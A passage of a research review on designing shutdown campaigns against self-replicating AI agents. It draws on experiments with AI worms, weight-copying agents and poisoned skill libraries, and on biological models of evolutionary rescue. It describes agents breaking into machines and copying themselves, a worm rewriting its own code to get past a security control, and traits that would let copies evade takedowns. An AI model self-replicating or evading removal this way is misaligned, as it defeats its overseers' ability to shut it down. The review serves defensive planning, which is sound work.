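# Designing shutdown campaigns against self-propagating AI agents without selecting for evasion

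## Self-propagating AI agents and the risk in removing only some of them

A self-propagating AI agent is an AI system that can set up working copies of itself on other machines without a person doing it. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent has software around the language model that lets it run commands, move files and open accounts, so it can carry out tasks with many steps. In contained test networks, researchers have watched such agents spread over several generations of copies. Less has happened outside the laboratory. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement, but treats full escape as still hypothetical. There is no public record of anyone having to shut down a spreading population of AI agents.

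A shutdown of self-propagating AI agents would probably miss some copies. A takedown is a coordinated action to disable copies of a replicating program or the services they depend on, and a partial takedown leaves some working copies behind. Those copies may have survived by luck, or because they differ from the removed ones in a way that helped them survive. In the second case, the population that grows back will be harder to remove. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and insects to insecticides, in this way. It is less clear how far the pattern holds for software, which copies itself more exactly than a bacterium does but can also rewrite itself on purpose.

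### Worms and botnets

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage later that year. Such worms need an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, the main bottleneck is exploits that work on widely used software, give high privileges and need no click from the user. Each worm also carries a fixed set of exploits, and patching the flaws they use has so far been enough to interrupt the spread, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). But many organisations patch late. The fix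 for the flaw behind both 2017 outbreaks had already been available for months.

A botnet is a collection of infected computers under common remote control. It can be built with a worm or a fraudulent email attachment. In the classic design, the operator sends instructions from a command server. Defenders who seize that server, or who redirect the infected machines' traffic to a server of their own (a sinkhole), can cut the operator off from the whole network without touching the infected machines. Those machines stay infected, and an operator who regains contact can use them again.

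An AI worm undermines both defences. Guan and colleagues built one whose copies examine each machine they meet and work out an attack for it, so defenders have no finite list of flaws to patch. The worm also has no command server.

### What a copy needs in order to run

Some agents copy their own model when they spread. A model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set in training. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes copying as the transfer of the weights, the prompts that give the agent its instructions, and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. The new copy then depends on no outside service. It needs electricity, a computer powerful enough to run the model, and a network connection if it is to spread. Air and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot contain such an agent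 at a single point and must disable every copy.

That independence has limits. In a smaller fraction of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from its own host. A copy made that way depends on the library when it is made. In the worm of Guan and colleagues, only infected machines with a graphics processor ran the model. Copies on weaker devices sent their questions to those machines, so a defender who cleaned the stronger machines would also have cut those copies off from the model until they found another host. Smaller models would reduce this dependence on stronger machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that models small enough for smart ovens and off-brand television boxes may be able to replicate within months.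 They see no central point for shutting off such a replicator, but say it might need days to double its numbers.

Other agents copy themselves without copying the model. The usual example is OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes an agent on this framework as a set of text files in a workspace. One of these files, SOUL.md, holds the agent's personality and values, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. The files come to about 50 KB. A model of 27 billion parameters, the size of one that Air and colleagues tested, takes up around 54 GB at two bytes per parameter, roughly a million times as much. To copy itself, a text-file agent puts its files on another server, fetches the framework from the public repository and starts it. The copy then needs that server, access to a model that someone else runs, and usually money to pay for both.

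Each of these needs gives some company a way to cut the agent off. The post *Personality Self-Replicators*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in March 2026 and gave text-file agents of this kind their name, drew a long discussion of this point. One commenter argued that model providers could not stop an agent that could switch between them or fall back on an open model on its own machine. The author replied that open models were then poor at long tasks, so the first such agents would depend on a handful of commercial providers, who would have a very powerful means of intervention. The author agreed that shutdown would get much harder once the agents were diverse enough. Open models have since improved, which weakens the author's reply, and an agent of one type can become the other.

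Some definitions of self-replication exclude agents that someone may still have to remove. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as the deployment of a complete replica, with model weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. A 50 KB agent that calls someone else's model would not meet this definition, but it can still multiply.

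### When a takedown selects

Selection changes the make-up of a population when its members differ from one another, pass those differences on to their copies, and survive or copy themselves at different rates because of them. If any of these conditions is missing, a takedown can leave survivors without making the population harder to remove.

Selection requires variation, which software can easily lack. A program that copies itself bit for bit produces no differences for selection to act on, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), an experiment in which models reproduced with heritable changes, notes that a lineage stops evolving once it copies itself perfectly. Agents can vary more than ordinary worms because their instructions, notes and choice of model can all change from copy to copy. Text is easier to change than weights, since useful changes to the weights take further training,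 which an agent that rents its model can hardly carry out.

Whether a survival advantage is inherited is easy to overlook. Suppose a copy survives because, by chance, it is hosted by a company that ignores police requests. Its offspring on other companies' servers are no safer than other copies. But if the copy's instructions lead it to prefer that company, its offspring will tend to end up there too, so the advantage is heritable.

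The difference between copies must also affect their chance of surviving. A power cut that destroys 99% of the copies at random leaves the mix roughly as it was. Most real takedowns instead exploit a particular weakness, so copies without it escape. An evasive variant is a copy that differs from the rest in a way that makes a given takedown less likely to remove it, and that passes the difference on. Whether a copy is evasive therefore depends on the takedown. A copy that runs its own weights has an advantage when model providers close accounts, but none when a hosting company wipes its servers.

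Agents that survive a takedown can become harder to remove in three ways, which call for different defences. In the simplest, evasive variants already existed and the takedown missed them. This effect depends on how varied the population was at the time and how unevenly the takedown removed different variants.

New evasive variants can also arise while the population is shrinking. Suppose one new copy in 10,000 is evasive by accident. If the agents make 500 more copies before the last one disappears, the chance that at least one is evasive is about 5%. If a slow campaign lets them make 5,000, the chance is about 39%. Biologists use the term evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population recovers because of a resistant variant, whether that variant was there from the start or arose during the decline.

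Directed adaptation is a change that a human operator or the agent itself makes deliberately in response to a takedown. An operator who learns how defenders found the copies can send a new version to every machine still within reach, even if no copy was different beforehand. An agent might do the same for itself. One participant in the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators* expected that agents would commonly work out which changes would help them operate and then deploy a copy with those changes. *Self-Replicating Language Models* uses the term "Lamarckian self-modification" for a lineage that inherits what it acquires, and distinguishes this from Darwinian evolution, a term whose application to AI agents is disputed. Redesign can help agents evade defenders faster than chance variation, because most chance variants are useless while a redesign is aimed at the takedown that prompted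 it. The two processes can also combine, because later copies inherit any deliberate change that ends up in an agent's files.

### A takedown of 1,000 copies

Suppose 10 of 1,000 copies are evasive, and a takedown removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 20% of the evasive ones. About 10 ordinary copies and 8 evasive ones remain, so the evasive share has risen from 1% to about 45%.

The takedown did not create a single evasive copy. Their number fell, from 10 to 8, and 18 copies can do far less harm than 1,000. The danger lies in regrowth. If the survivors multiply back to 1,000, with both kinds copying themselves equally fast, and the defenders repeat the same takedown, the result is much worse:

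| Stage | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takedown | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| After the takedown | 10 | 8 | 45% |
| After regrowth to 1,000 | 553 | 447 | 45% |
| After the same takedown again | 6 | 358 | 98% |

The first takedown removed 98% of all copies, and the second removed only 64%. Regrowth from 18 copies to 1,000 requires a little under six doublings, which would take weeks at the pace Zhou and Freeman expect of small replicators.

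The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies after a takedown equals the ratio before it, multiplied by the evasive copies' chance of survival and divided by the ordinary copies' chance. In the example, that is (10/990) × (0.80/0.01), or about 0.81 evasive copies for every ordinary one. Because the ratio also depends on how many ordinary copies survive, the evasive share alone can mislead. If 8 evasive copies survive, a takedown that removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies leaves a population that is 89% evasive, while one that removes only 90% leaves a population that is 7% evasive. The more thorough takedown is still better, because it leaves about 9 copies in total instead of 107.

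What happens next depends on how fast each kind of agent copies itself. The example assumed equal speeds, which is generous to the evasive copies if evasion slows copying. If they doubled only four times while the ordinary copies doubled six times, their share would fall back to about 17%. But evasive copies can also grow faster after a removal if the ordinary copies had occupied most of the vulnerable machines, because those machines are now free. This faster growth of resistant survivors, once the susceptible rivals that held them back are gone, is called competitive release.

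Defenders can prevent regrowth if they keep searching after the first sweep. The eight will die out if this search holds the reproduction number below one for the evasive copies too. The reproduction number is the average number of new working copies that one copy produces before it is removed. Even if no copy was ever evasive, a cleaned network can refill through reseeding, in which new copies arrive from a source that the takedown has not closed, such as an operator who still has the original files.

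Medicine and farming have names for three ways of changing these numbers. A high dose is a treatment strong enough to kill partly resistant individuals as well as susceptible ones. In the example, raising the share of evasive copies removed from 20% to 90% would leave one on average instead of eight. A combination applies two or more independent methods to the same targets at the same time. If a second method removed 99% of all copies, evasive or not, the chance that none of the ten evasive copies survived both would be about 92%. A refuge is an area or group deliberately left untreated so that susceptible individuals survive. This conflicts with the usual aim of a shutdown, and the case for it depends on biology that software may not share.

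### Where the question came from

In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to Air and colleagues' summary, it treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Sixteen months later, *Personality Self-Replicators* emphasised evolution, arguing that text-file agents improve both because each agent looks for ways around the obstacles it meets and because the agents that spread best leave the most copies. The post warns that although companies might suppress such agents early on, shutdown may become much harder, or even impossible, once the agents have begun to evolve.

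Some readers took this as a path to catastrophe. The author was less sure, replying that many evolutionary lineages go extinct. How bad things got would depend, among many other factors, on how well the agents could hide from model providers and how well the average altered copy did compared with its parent. In the post's account, the agents evolve because they spread, whether or not anyone is trying to remove them. A takedown adds further selection pressure, and defenders choose the takedown's timing, reach and method.

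## Experiments with AI models that copy themselves

Selection can favor evasive agents only if copies inherit differences that affect how well they survive or spread. Researchers have so far designed experiments to test whether a model can copy itself at all, so most of their evidence about variation and inheritance is incidental.

### From separate steps to a chain of copies

In April 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups. AISI found that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the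 machines. It also cautioned that a model able to do every part might still fail to put them together.

In a 2025 study, researchers at Fudan University tested whether Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, could carry out the whole process of copying itself to another machine. They gave it direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts.

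In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research combined the two steps by telling an agent to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of 36 runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81% of 36, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Almost all of the improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in every run, but it transferred the model's weights in only 8 runs and got the new copy to answer questions in 2.

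The 81% is the rate at which Opus installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than itself, because it had no access to its own weights. The open models that copied themselves succeeded less often, Qwen3.6-27B in 33% of runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 19%. These rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124.

The copies could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, after a single initial instruction. In longer series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, first-generation copies produced a working copy in 9% of attempts, and second-generation copies in 6%. At 9%, a copy needs 11 or 12 attempts on average to produce one more, so its reproduction number would exceed one only if it stayed undisturbed for that long.

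The targets were deliberately weak. Each ran a web application with one planted flaw and no defensive software, and the agent's instructions named the machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. His objection applies more to breaking in than to installing the copy, where the models had improved most.

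### Spreading through a network

Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a worm that had to find its own targets. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. On average it installed itself on 20.4 of the 33, and in two runs the line of descent reached seven generations. Only 44% of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and the failures were mostly due to mistakes in the code the model wrote. The worm still spread because other copies retried the machines where the first had failed.

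Once a copy controlled a machine, it installed itself there in 88% of cases, using tools the researchers had prepared. The network was as favourable to the worm as the Palisade targets. Every machine had at least one flaw, all of them could reach one another, and none ran security software. During the main runs, a shared pool of graphics processors ran the model for every copy, so the worm did not have to set up the model on captured hardware. In a separate test, it succeeded in doing so in 69% of 32 attempts.

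Both experiments relied on powerful graphics processors. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spread on the open internet is probably the scarcity of suitable servers that an agent can both reach and break into. Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, therefore tested whether cheap household devices could serve instead. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also networked 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that this model produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 43 minutes.

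In another of the Anthropic tests, the larger open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices on a simulated network in four of five trials. The devices required no password, and Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object more fundamentally that the model in control ran on other hardware. If so, the test did not show that a model small enough for such devices could organise its own spread. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

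### How fast the copies multiplied

The chain across four countries took 2 hours and 41 minutes to produce three copies, or about 54 minutes each. Air and colleagues give 30 to 60 minutes as the usual range. These times cover only successful copies by agents that already had a target. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded about one time in three. If its failed attempts took as long as its successful ones, a new copy would take closer to three hours on average, plus any time spent looking for a target.

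The Toronto worm was much slower, taking about five days to reach half the network. It had to consult the model hundreds of times for each machine, and Guan and colleagues expect it to speed up as models and hardware improve. Growth was roughly linear at first, at about three machines a day, then slowed as the worm ran into the machines that were hardest to enter. If every copy had reproduced independently at a constant rate, growth would have accelerated as copies accumulated. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a doubling time that would safely apply to a larger network.

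No one has measured a replicator's doubling time on household devices. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, but they acknowledge that they do not yet have a complete replicator.

Even the slower of the two measured speeds could matter in practice, because faster spread gives defenders less time to respond. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The worm in the Toronto network passed the halfway mark five days sooner than that.

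### Which differences the copies inherited

Air and colleagues found plenty of variation between copies in folder locations, start-up scripts and settings. The copies had the same weights and, in the four-country chain, the same starting instruction, but the agents improvised the installation. A defender who searched for one file path would miss some copies.

Copies don't necessarily inherit that variation. If each agent improvises its own setup, one with an unusual folder name will make copies that use other folder names. Differences caused by the hardware, such as the settings a model needs on one brand of television box, are probably not inherited.

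In the Toronto experiment, each new copy inherited its parent's knowledge of which targets remained, and a password that one copy found became available to all the others. This sharing helps the whole population at once and reduces the differences in knowledge that selection can act on. If one copy learned something from a takedown, the rest could in principle learn it too before any of them had reproduced.

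On several occasions, the Toronto worm also rewrote its own code after a failed attack, in some cases to get past a local security control. The researchers had not instructed it to improve itself. Because the worm transfers its own code to each new machine, later copies could inherit a rewrite. The main results do not follow any rewritten version through later generations, so they do not show whether later copies inherited the changes or gained an advantage from them. Still, the rewriting shows that directed adaptation does not require a human operator, at least in response to a failed attack.

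The clearest evidence of inheritance comes from an experiment in which the agents themselves did not spread. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that keep a library of "skills", small programs written during earlier tasks. For each new task, the agent looks up the five most similar skills, uses them as examples to write a new one, and adds it to the library. The researchers planted eight malicious skills, designed to invite imitation, among 232 harmless ones. Agents running on six different models reproduced the harmful code in 20% to 42% of 153 tasks. The library then held 4.9 to 9 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted. Even without the features that invited imitation, agents running on DeepSeek-V4 copied the harmful code in 11% of tasks.

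An infected skill kept its harmful code from one copy to the next, while the agent gave each new version its own name and adapted it to the task. Some versions were also likely to spread more than others, because a general-purpose skill serves as an example in many later tasks and a narrow one in few. Selection could act on such differences, but the breadth of a skill seems to have depended largely on the model that wrote it, and Wu and colleagues ran each model separately. Differences in breadth within one model's library may therefore have reflected the model more than the skill it had copied. If agents on several models shared a library, skills from the models that write broadly would probably make up a growing share of the infection.

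### What defenders could have noticed

A copy of Qwen3.5-122B is hard to hide on a quiet network because the agent has to move about 119 GB of weights, start a new model server and put a heavy load on the graphics processors. Air and colleagues point out that companies working with AI do all of this routinely, so it attracts less attention there. Their agents also moved the weights in several different ways, so defenders have no single transfer pattern to look for.

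The Toronto worm left regular traces, such as reusing the same passwords on different machines and connecting back to other copies. Guan and colleagues deliberately did not tell it to cover its tracks. The experiment shows what traces such a worm can leave, but it included no detection system to catch them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation. It adds that defenders can still block the worm's routes by dividing up networks, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating machines and patching.

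It is uncertain how long those traces would remain useful. Guan and colleagues warn that a future attacker could use the same reasoning ability to evade detection.

Wu and colleagues tested whether several existing detectors could find infected skills. A blocklist of known names caught none of the planted skills. A classifier caught malicious ones but also flagged 47% of the harmless entries, far too many to delete entries based on its flags alone. The agents' own versions were also a problem for checks on outside submissions, because they had new names and came from an agent the system already trusted.

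### What happened after the source was withdrawn

Wu and colleagues also tested whether infected skills would persist without the originals. They ran the agents for five more rounds and, between rounds, replaced a random half of the unplanted skills with newly written ones. In one version of the test the eight planted skills stayed in the library throughout. In the other, the researchers withdrew them after the initial round. The results differed sharply between models:

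| Model | Tasks producing an infected skill in a single round | After the planted skills were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 37% | Rose to 68% by the fifth round |
| Gemma4 | 24% | Rose slightly, to 29% |
| Devstral | 37% | Held steady |
| GPT-OSS | 20% | Declined slowly |
| MiniMax | 20% | Returned to baseline at once |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 42% | Returned to baseline at once |

Gemma4's small rise could be due to chance because there were only 153 tasks, but its infection clearly did not disappear. Withdrawing the source had practically no effect on Qwen3's infection rate, which reached 67% when the planted skills stayed and 68% when they were removed.

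DeepSeek-V4 copied the harmful code more often than any other model, but its infection collapsed because its agents wrote skills so specific to one task that none of the infected ones came up later as examples. Infected skills written by Qwen3 and Gemma4 were general enough to come up in about 65% of tasks. An infection could sustain itself only if agents both found the infected skills again and copied them. A defender who measured only how often each model copied the code would have expected DeepSeek-V4 to be the hardest case.

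Replacing more of the library made the infection spread further in tests with DeepSeek-V4. The infection never grew beyond its initial rate when the researchers replaced a quarter of the skills each round, but it reached 60% and was still rising at the end when they replaced three-quarters. The replacements came from the agents' own output, which was infected, so faster turnover brought in more infected skills. A defender who wipes a library and lets the same agents refill it could have the same problem.

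Wu and colleagues got better results from targeting the copying itself, with a fixed instruction that discouraged agents from reproducing the suspicious parts of the examples they read. The instruction reduced the share of tasks producing an infected skill to at most 6.7%, with no significant loss in completed work. It applied to both the planted skills and their descendants, so renaming a skill did not get around the instruction. The effect varied by model, and Wu and colleagues recommend combining the instruction with a quarantine for new skills.

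### No experiment has yet tested a takedown

Wu and colleagues describe withdrawing the planted skills as a model of a takedown. The withdrawal removed the originals but left all their descendants in place. The result shows that an infection can outlast its source, but not whether removal favours evasive variants. A test of selection would have to remove most of a varied population by a method that some members could escape, let the survivors multiply, and then apply the same method again.

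None of these experiments did that with AI agents, and none followed competing variants of an agent over several generations to see which left more copies. *Self-Replicating Language Models* let models reproduce with heritable changes, but the studies of agents spreading from machine to machine did not examine evolution. Air and colleagues stopped their chain after the third copy, which was still working and could have continued the chain.

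Claims about how these agents would respond to a shutdown are inferences from their design. Guan and colleagues argue that disabling any subset of infected machines would not stop their worm, because the remaining copies would carry on and could reinfect cleaned machines. They report no trial in which anyone removed copies. Their claim also looks too strong, because disabling every machine that ran the model would leave the remaining copies with no model to use. Zhou and Freeman's view that a household replicator would be hard to shut down is also an inference.

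There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. All the copies in these experiments ran on machines that researchers had set up, and Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) notes that Anthropic's study does not show an autonomous AI worm operating in the wild. Some of the behaviors such a worm would need have been seen separately. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills on public marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones, but attackers had submitted these themselves, and they were not copies written by agents. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operations. People still stepped in at four to six critical points in each campaign, and the account does not describe the model copying itself.

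The agents in the Palisade and Toronto experiments spread because people gave them that goal. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although models' measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. That evidence is a year old, and later models may behave differently.

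## Mathematical models of how removal selects for survivors

Biologists have spent decades modelling what happens when a treatment kills most of a population of bacteria, insects or tumour cells. Their equations give the chance that a shrinking population recovers and show which kinds of removal lower it. No one has measured the inputs to these equations for AI agents, such as how often a new copy is evasive, so the numbers used for agents here are only illustrations.

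### The chance of evolutionary rescue

Suppose N ordinary copies are running when a takedown begins. Each copy makes an average of b new copies a day, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of d per day, so a copy lasts 1/d days on average. If d is greater than b, the population shrinks, and about N × exp(−(d − b)t) copies are left after t days.

The remaining copies go on reproducing while the population shrinks. If each running copy makes b new copies a day, the population produces Nb/(d − b) new copies in total before the last one is gone. If each new copy has a chance u of being an evasive variant, the expected number of evasive variants is Nbu/(d − b).

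An evasive variant can still disappear through bad luck, for example because someone switches off its host before it has copied itself. Let e be the chance that it establishes itself, meaning that its line of descendants does not die out. The expected number of established variants is then Nbue/(d − b). When events are rare and independent, the chance that none of them happens is the exponential of minus the expected number. The chance of evolutionary rescue is the chance that at least one happens:

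P = 1 − exp(−Nbue / (d − b))

Suppose 10,000 copies each make 0.1 new copies a day, each new copy has a 0.0001 chance of being evasive (u), and each evasive copy has a 0.5 chance of establishing itself (e). If defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.2 a day, the population halves about once a week and makes about 10,000 more copies before it disappears. On average, one of these is evasive, so the chance of rescue, meaning that at least one evasive copy establishes itself, is about 39%. At a removal rate of 1.1 a day, an ordinary copy lasts about 22 hours on average. The population then makes only about 1,000 more copies, and the chance of rescue falls to about 5%.

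The value of e depends on how well the takedown works against the evasive copies. In the simplest model, it equals one minus the ratio of their removal rate to their copying rate. If they copy themselves 0.1 times a day, e = 0.5 means defenders still remove them at a rate of 0.05 a day, which gives them a reproduction number of 2. If defenders could raise that rate to 0.1, e would fall to zero and no evasive variant could rescue the population.

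Rescue models from different fields share this structure. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, compared a model from conservation biology, where rescue is the goal, with one from medicine, where it is harmful. Both reduce to the size of the declining population multiplied by the rate at which it produces resistant variants and by the chance that such a variant establishes itself. Both also assume that a single change is enough for resistance. Alexander and colleagues suspect that rescue in several steps matters too, especially when conditions change severely.

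The formula also assumes that u stays constant, but directed adaptation would change it. *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) describes a similar problem with drugs that raise the mutation rate, because a higher dose can then produce more resistant mutants. In the example, faster removal cuts the number of new copies tenfold. If it also led the agents to rewrite themselves, so that new copies were ten times as likely to be evasive, the benefit would disappear.

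### Variants that exist before the takedown

If k evasive copies are already running when the takedown begins, the chance that all of them fail to establish themselves is (1 − e) multiplied by itself k times. Rescue fails only if these copies and all the new variants fail, so its chance becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − e)^k × exp(−Nbue / (d − b))

With the same numbers as before, a few existing variants are enough to cancel most of the benefit of speed:

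| Evasive copies at the start | Chance of rescue, slow removal (d = 0.2) | Chance of rescue, fast removal (d = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 5% |
| 1 | 70% | 52% |
| 5 | 98% | 97% |

The table is based on the assumption that removing ordinary copies faster does not affect the evasive ones. A defender facing five evasive copies would gain far more from a method that reduced e.

*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) compares the number of variants present when a population starts to decline with the number that would arise during the decline, to find which source is more likely to save the population. Existing variants matter more if their share of the population exceeds the rate at which each individual produces new ones, divided by the rate of decline. For the agents, this threshold is one copy in 10,000 under slow removal and one in 100,000 under fast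 removal, so the outcome of a faster takedown depends more on variants that existed before it began.

If evasion slows copying, competition with ordinary copies keeps evasive variants rare but does not eliminate them, because new ones keep appearing. In a population that has long been stable, the expected number of evasive copies is N times the rate at which each copy produces variants, divided by the reduction in growth rate that evasion causes. In the example, each copy produces 0.00001 variants a day. If evasive copies reproduce 10% more slowly than ordinary ones, their growth rate is lower by 0.01 a day, and about 10 of the 10,000 copies would be evasive. Alexander and colleagues report that researchers in both conservation and medicine expect existing variants to be the main source of rescue under a wide range of conditions, though few experiments have tested this.

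A population on its way to rescue can at first shrink like one on its way to extinction. Orr and Unckless describe the total as a U-shaped curve, which falls as the ordinary individuals die and rises as the resistant ones multiply. Suppose that one evasive copy was present at the start of the slow takedown and established itself. By their method, the total would fall for about two months, from 10,000 copies to about 65, before it began to grow. Two-thirds of those 65 would already be evasive, but defenders who tracked only the total would have seen only the decline.

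### Competitive release and the dispute over aggressive treatment

A variant's chance of establishing itself also depends on how many rivals it has. Suppose that each ordinary copy makes 0.1 new copies a day when every vulnerable machine is free, and that this rate falls in proportion to the share of machines already taken. If routine clean-up removes copies of every kind at a rate of 0.05 a day, ordinary copies will settle at half of the machines. Each copy of an evasive variant that replicates 20% more slowly would then make an average of only 0.8 new copies before being removed, and the variant would die out. If a takedown removed the ordinary copies but not the variant, each variant copy would initially make an average of 1.6 new copies before routine clean-up removed it, and the variant would spread. This effect, called competitive release, would be weak where agents occupied only a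 few of the machines they could use.

Competitive release is central to a long argument in medicine. Doctors have traditionally followed the physician Paul Ehrlich's advice to "hit hard", because a high dose kills susceptible microbes before they can produce many resistant mutants and also kills partly resistant microbes. In 2011 Read, Day and Huijben challenged this rule, arguing that a strong drug gives the greatest possible advantage to the microbes it cannot kill. In Infection Control Today's *Aggressive Drug Therapy Aids Superbug Evolution*, Day accepted that doctors may sometimes need overwhelming force but wanted them to be clear about when and why.

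Day and Read later turned the argument into a general model. They write the chance that resistance emerges as 1 − exp(−H), where the hazard H is the sum of one part due to new mutants and another due to resistant microbes already present. This has the same structure as the rescue formula above, except that a mutant's chance of establishing itself now rises as the drug removes its competitors. A higher dose therefore reduces the number of new mutants but helps any resistant microbes that do appear or were already present.

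Which effect is larger depends on the dose. With no drug, the ordinary strain keeps resistant microbes rare, and an extreme dose would kill even the resistant ones, so the hazard must be greatest somewhere in between. In all the models Day and Read tried, it had a single peak. The best dose is therefore either the smallest that works or the largest the patient can tolerate.

In their worked example, a single difference reversed the advice. They simulated an infection in two versions that differed only in how much drug it took to suppress the resistant strain. The high dose was better when the largest tolerable dose could suppress that strain, and the smallest effective dose was better when it could not. In the second version, high doses led to few but very large outbreaks of resistance, while low doses led to more outbreaks, most of them too small to matter. However, the low dose relied partly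 on the simulated patient's immune system, which could also clear the infection. A small group of evasive agents would face nothing comparable unless defenders kept searching for them.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as failure. In 2014, Ankomah and Levin defended aggressive treatment with a model in which they counted resistance as having emerged as soon as a single resistant microbe appeared. Day and Read agree that a high dose does better by that measure, but they count resistance as emerging only when resistant microbes are numerous enough to cause symptoms or infect someone else. Ankomah and Levin's stricter measure seems more suitable for a takedown meant to remove every copy, since one surviving agent may be able to restart the population.

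Colijn and Cohen (2015), in *How competition governs whether moderate or aggressive treatment minimizes antibiotic resistance*, trace much of the remaining disagreement to different assumptions about how strongly resistant and susceptible microbes compete within a patient. *The path of least resistance* (2014), a review by Kouyos and colleagues, called the available evidence on the question very limited, although the review covered nearly 70 studies, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

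The best treatment for one patient may also not be the best for everyone else. *Aggressive or moderate drug therapy for infectious diseases?* (Scire, Hozé and Uecker, 2019) models this trade-off. A company that clears its own network could face a similar conflict if the copies it misses spread to other companies.

### Why two independent methods are harder to evade

If one new copy in 10,000 evades a first method of removal and, independently, one in 10,000 evades a second, only one in 100 million evades both. In the slow takedown, the population makes 10,000 more copies before it disappears. Using both methods together would reduce the chance of rescue from 39% to about 0.005%, even if they removed ordinary copies no faster than one method alone.

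The calculation assumes that both methods reach every copy. Suppose the second method misses 5% of the population, for example because a hosting company refuses to cooperate. The 500 copies on that company's servers face only the first method and will make about 500 more copies as they decline. The chance that one of these evades the first method and establishes itself is about 2.5%, some 500 times the chance for the whole population under both methods. Its descendants could then multiply on those servers until one of them also evaded the second method.

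It also requires that no single change defeats both methods. If one new copy in a million had such a change, the chance of rescue would be about 0.5%, a hundred times higher than if the methods were independent. Doctors call this cross-resistance. An agent might get the same effect by moving to a country where neither model providers nor hosting companies cooperate with the defenders.

*Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* (Dabi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations in simulated tumours of about a million cells. When each mutation could defeat only one drug, giving both drugs together worked better than giving them one after the other at the best possible time. This held even when the combined drugs were much weaker than those given in sequence.

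In further simulations, one resistance mutation in ten worked against both drugs. Giving the drugs together was still better than giving them one after the other if such a mutation gave less than about 40% of the protection that a specialised mutation gave against its own drug. At 50%, the combination eliminated the tumour in 10% of simulations, while a well-timed sequence did so in 63%. While only the first drug was in use, cells with full resistance to it outcompeted those with partial resistance to both, so fewer of the partially resistant cells remained when the second drug was introduced. When mutations gave nearly full protection against both drugs, the sequence also failed much of the time.

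Dabi and colleagues also varied the relative strength of the two drugs while keeping their combined killing power constant. The tumour was most likely to disappear when both drugs were equally strong, even if resistance to one arose far more often than resistance to the other. Pairing a strong method with a very weak one gives much less protection than multiplying the odds of resistance to each would suggest.

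### High dose with a refuge

Unlike bacteria, insects inherit one copy of each gene from each parent. Bt crops carry genes for insect-killing toxins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. To delay resistance, farmers plant part of the land with non-Bt crops as a refuge. This strategy works best when resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect needs two resistant gene copies to survive the toxin.

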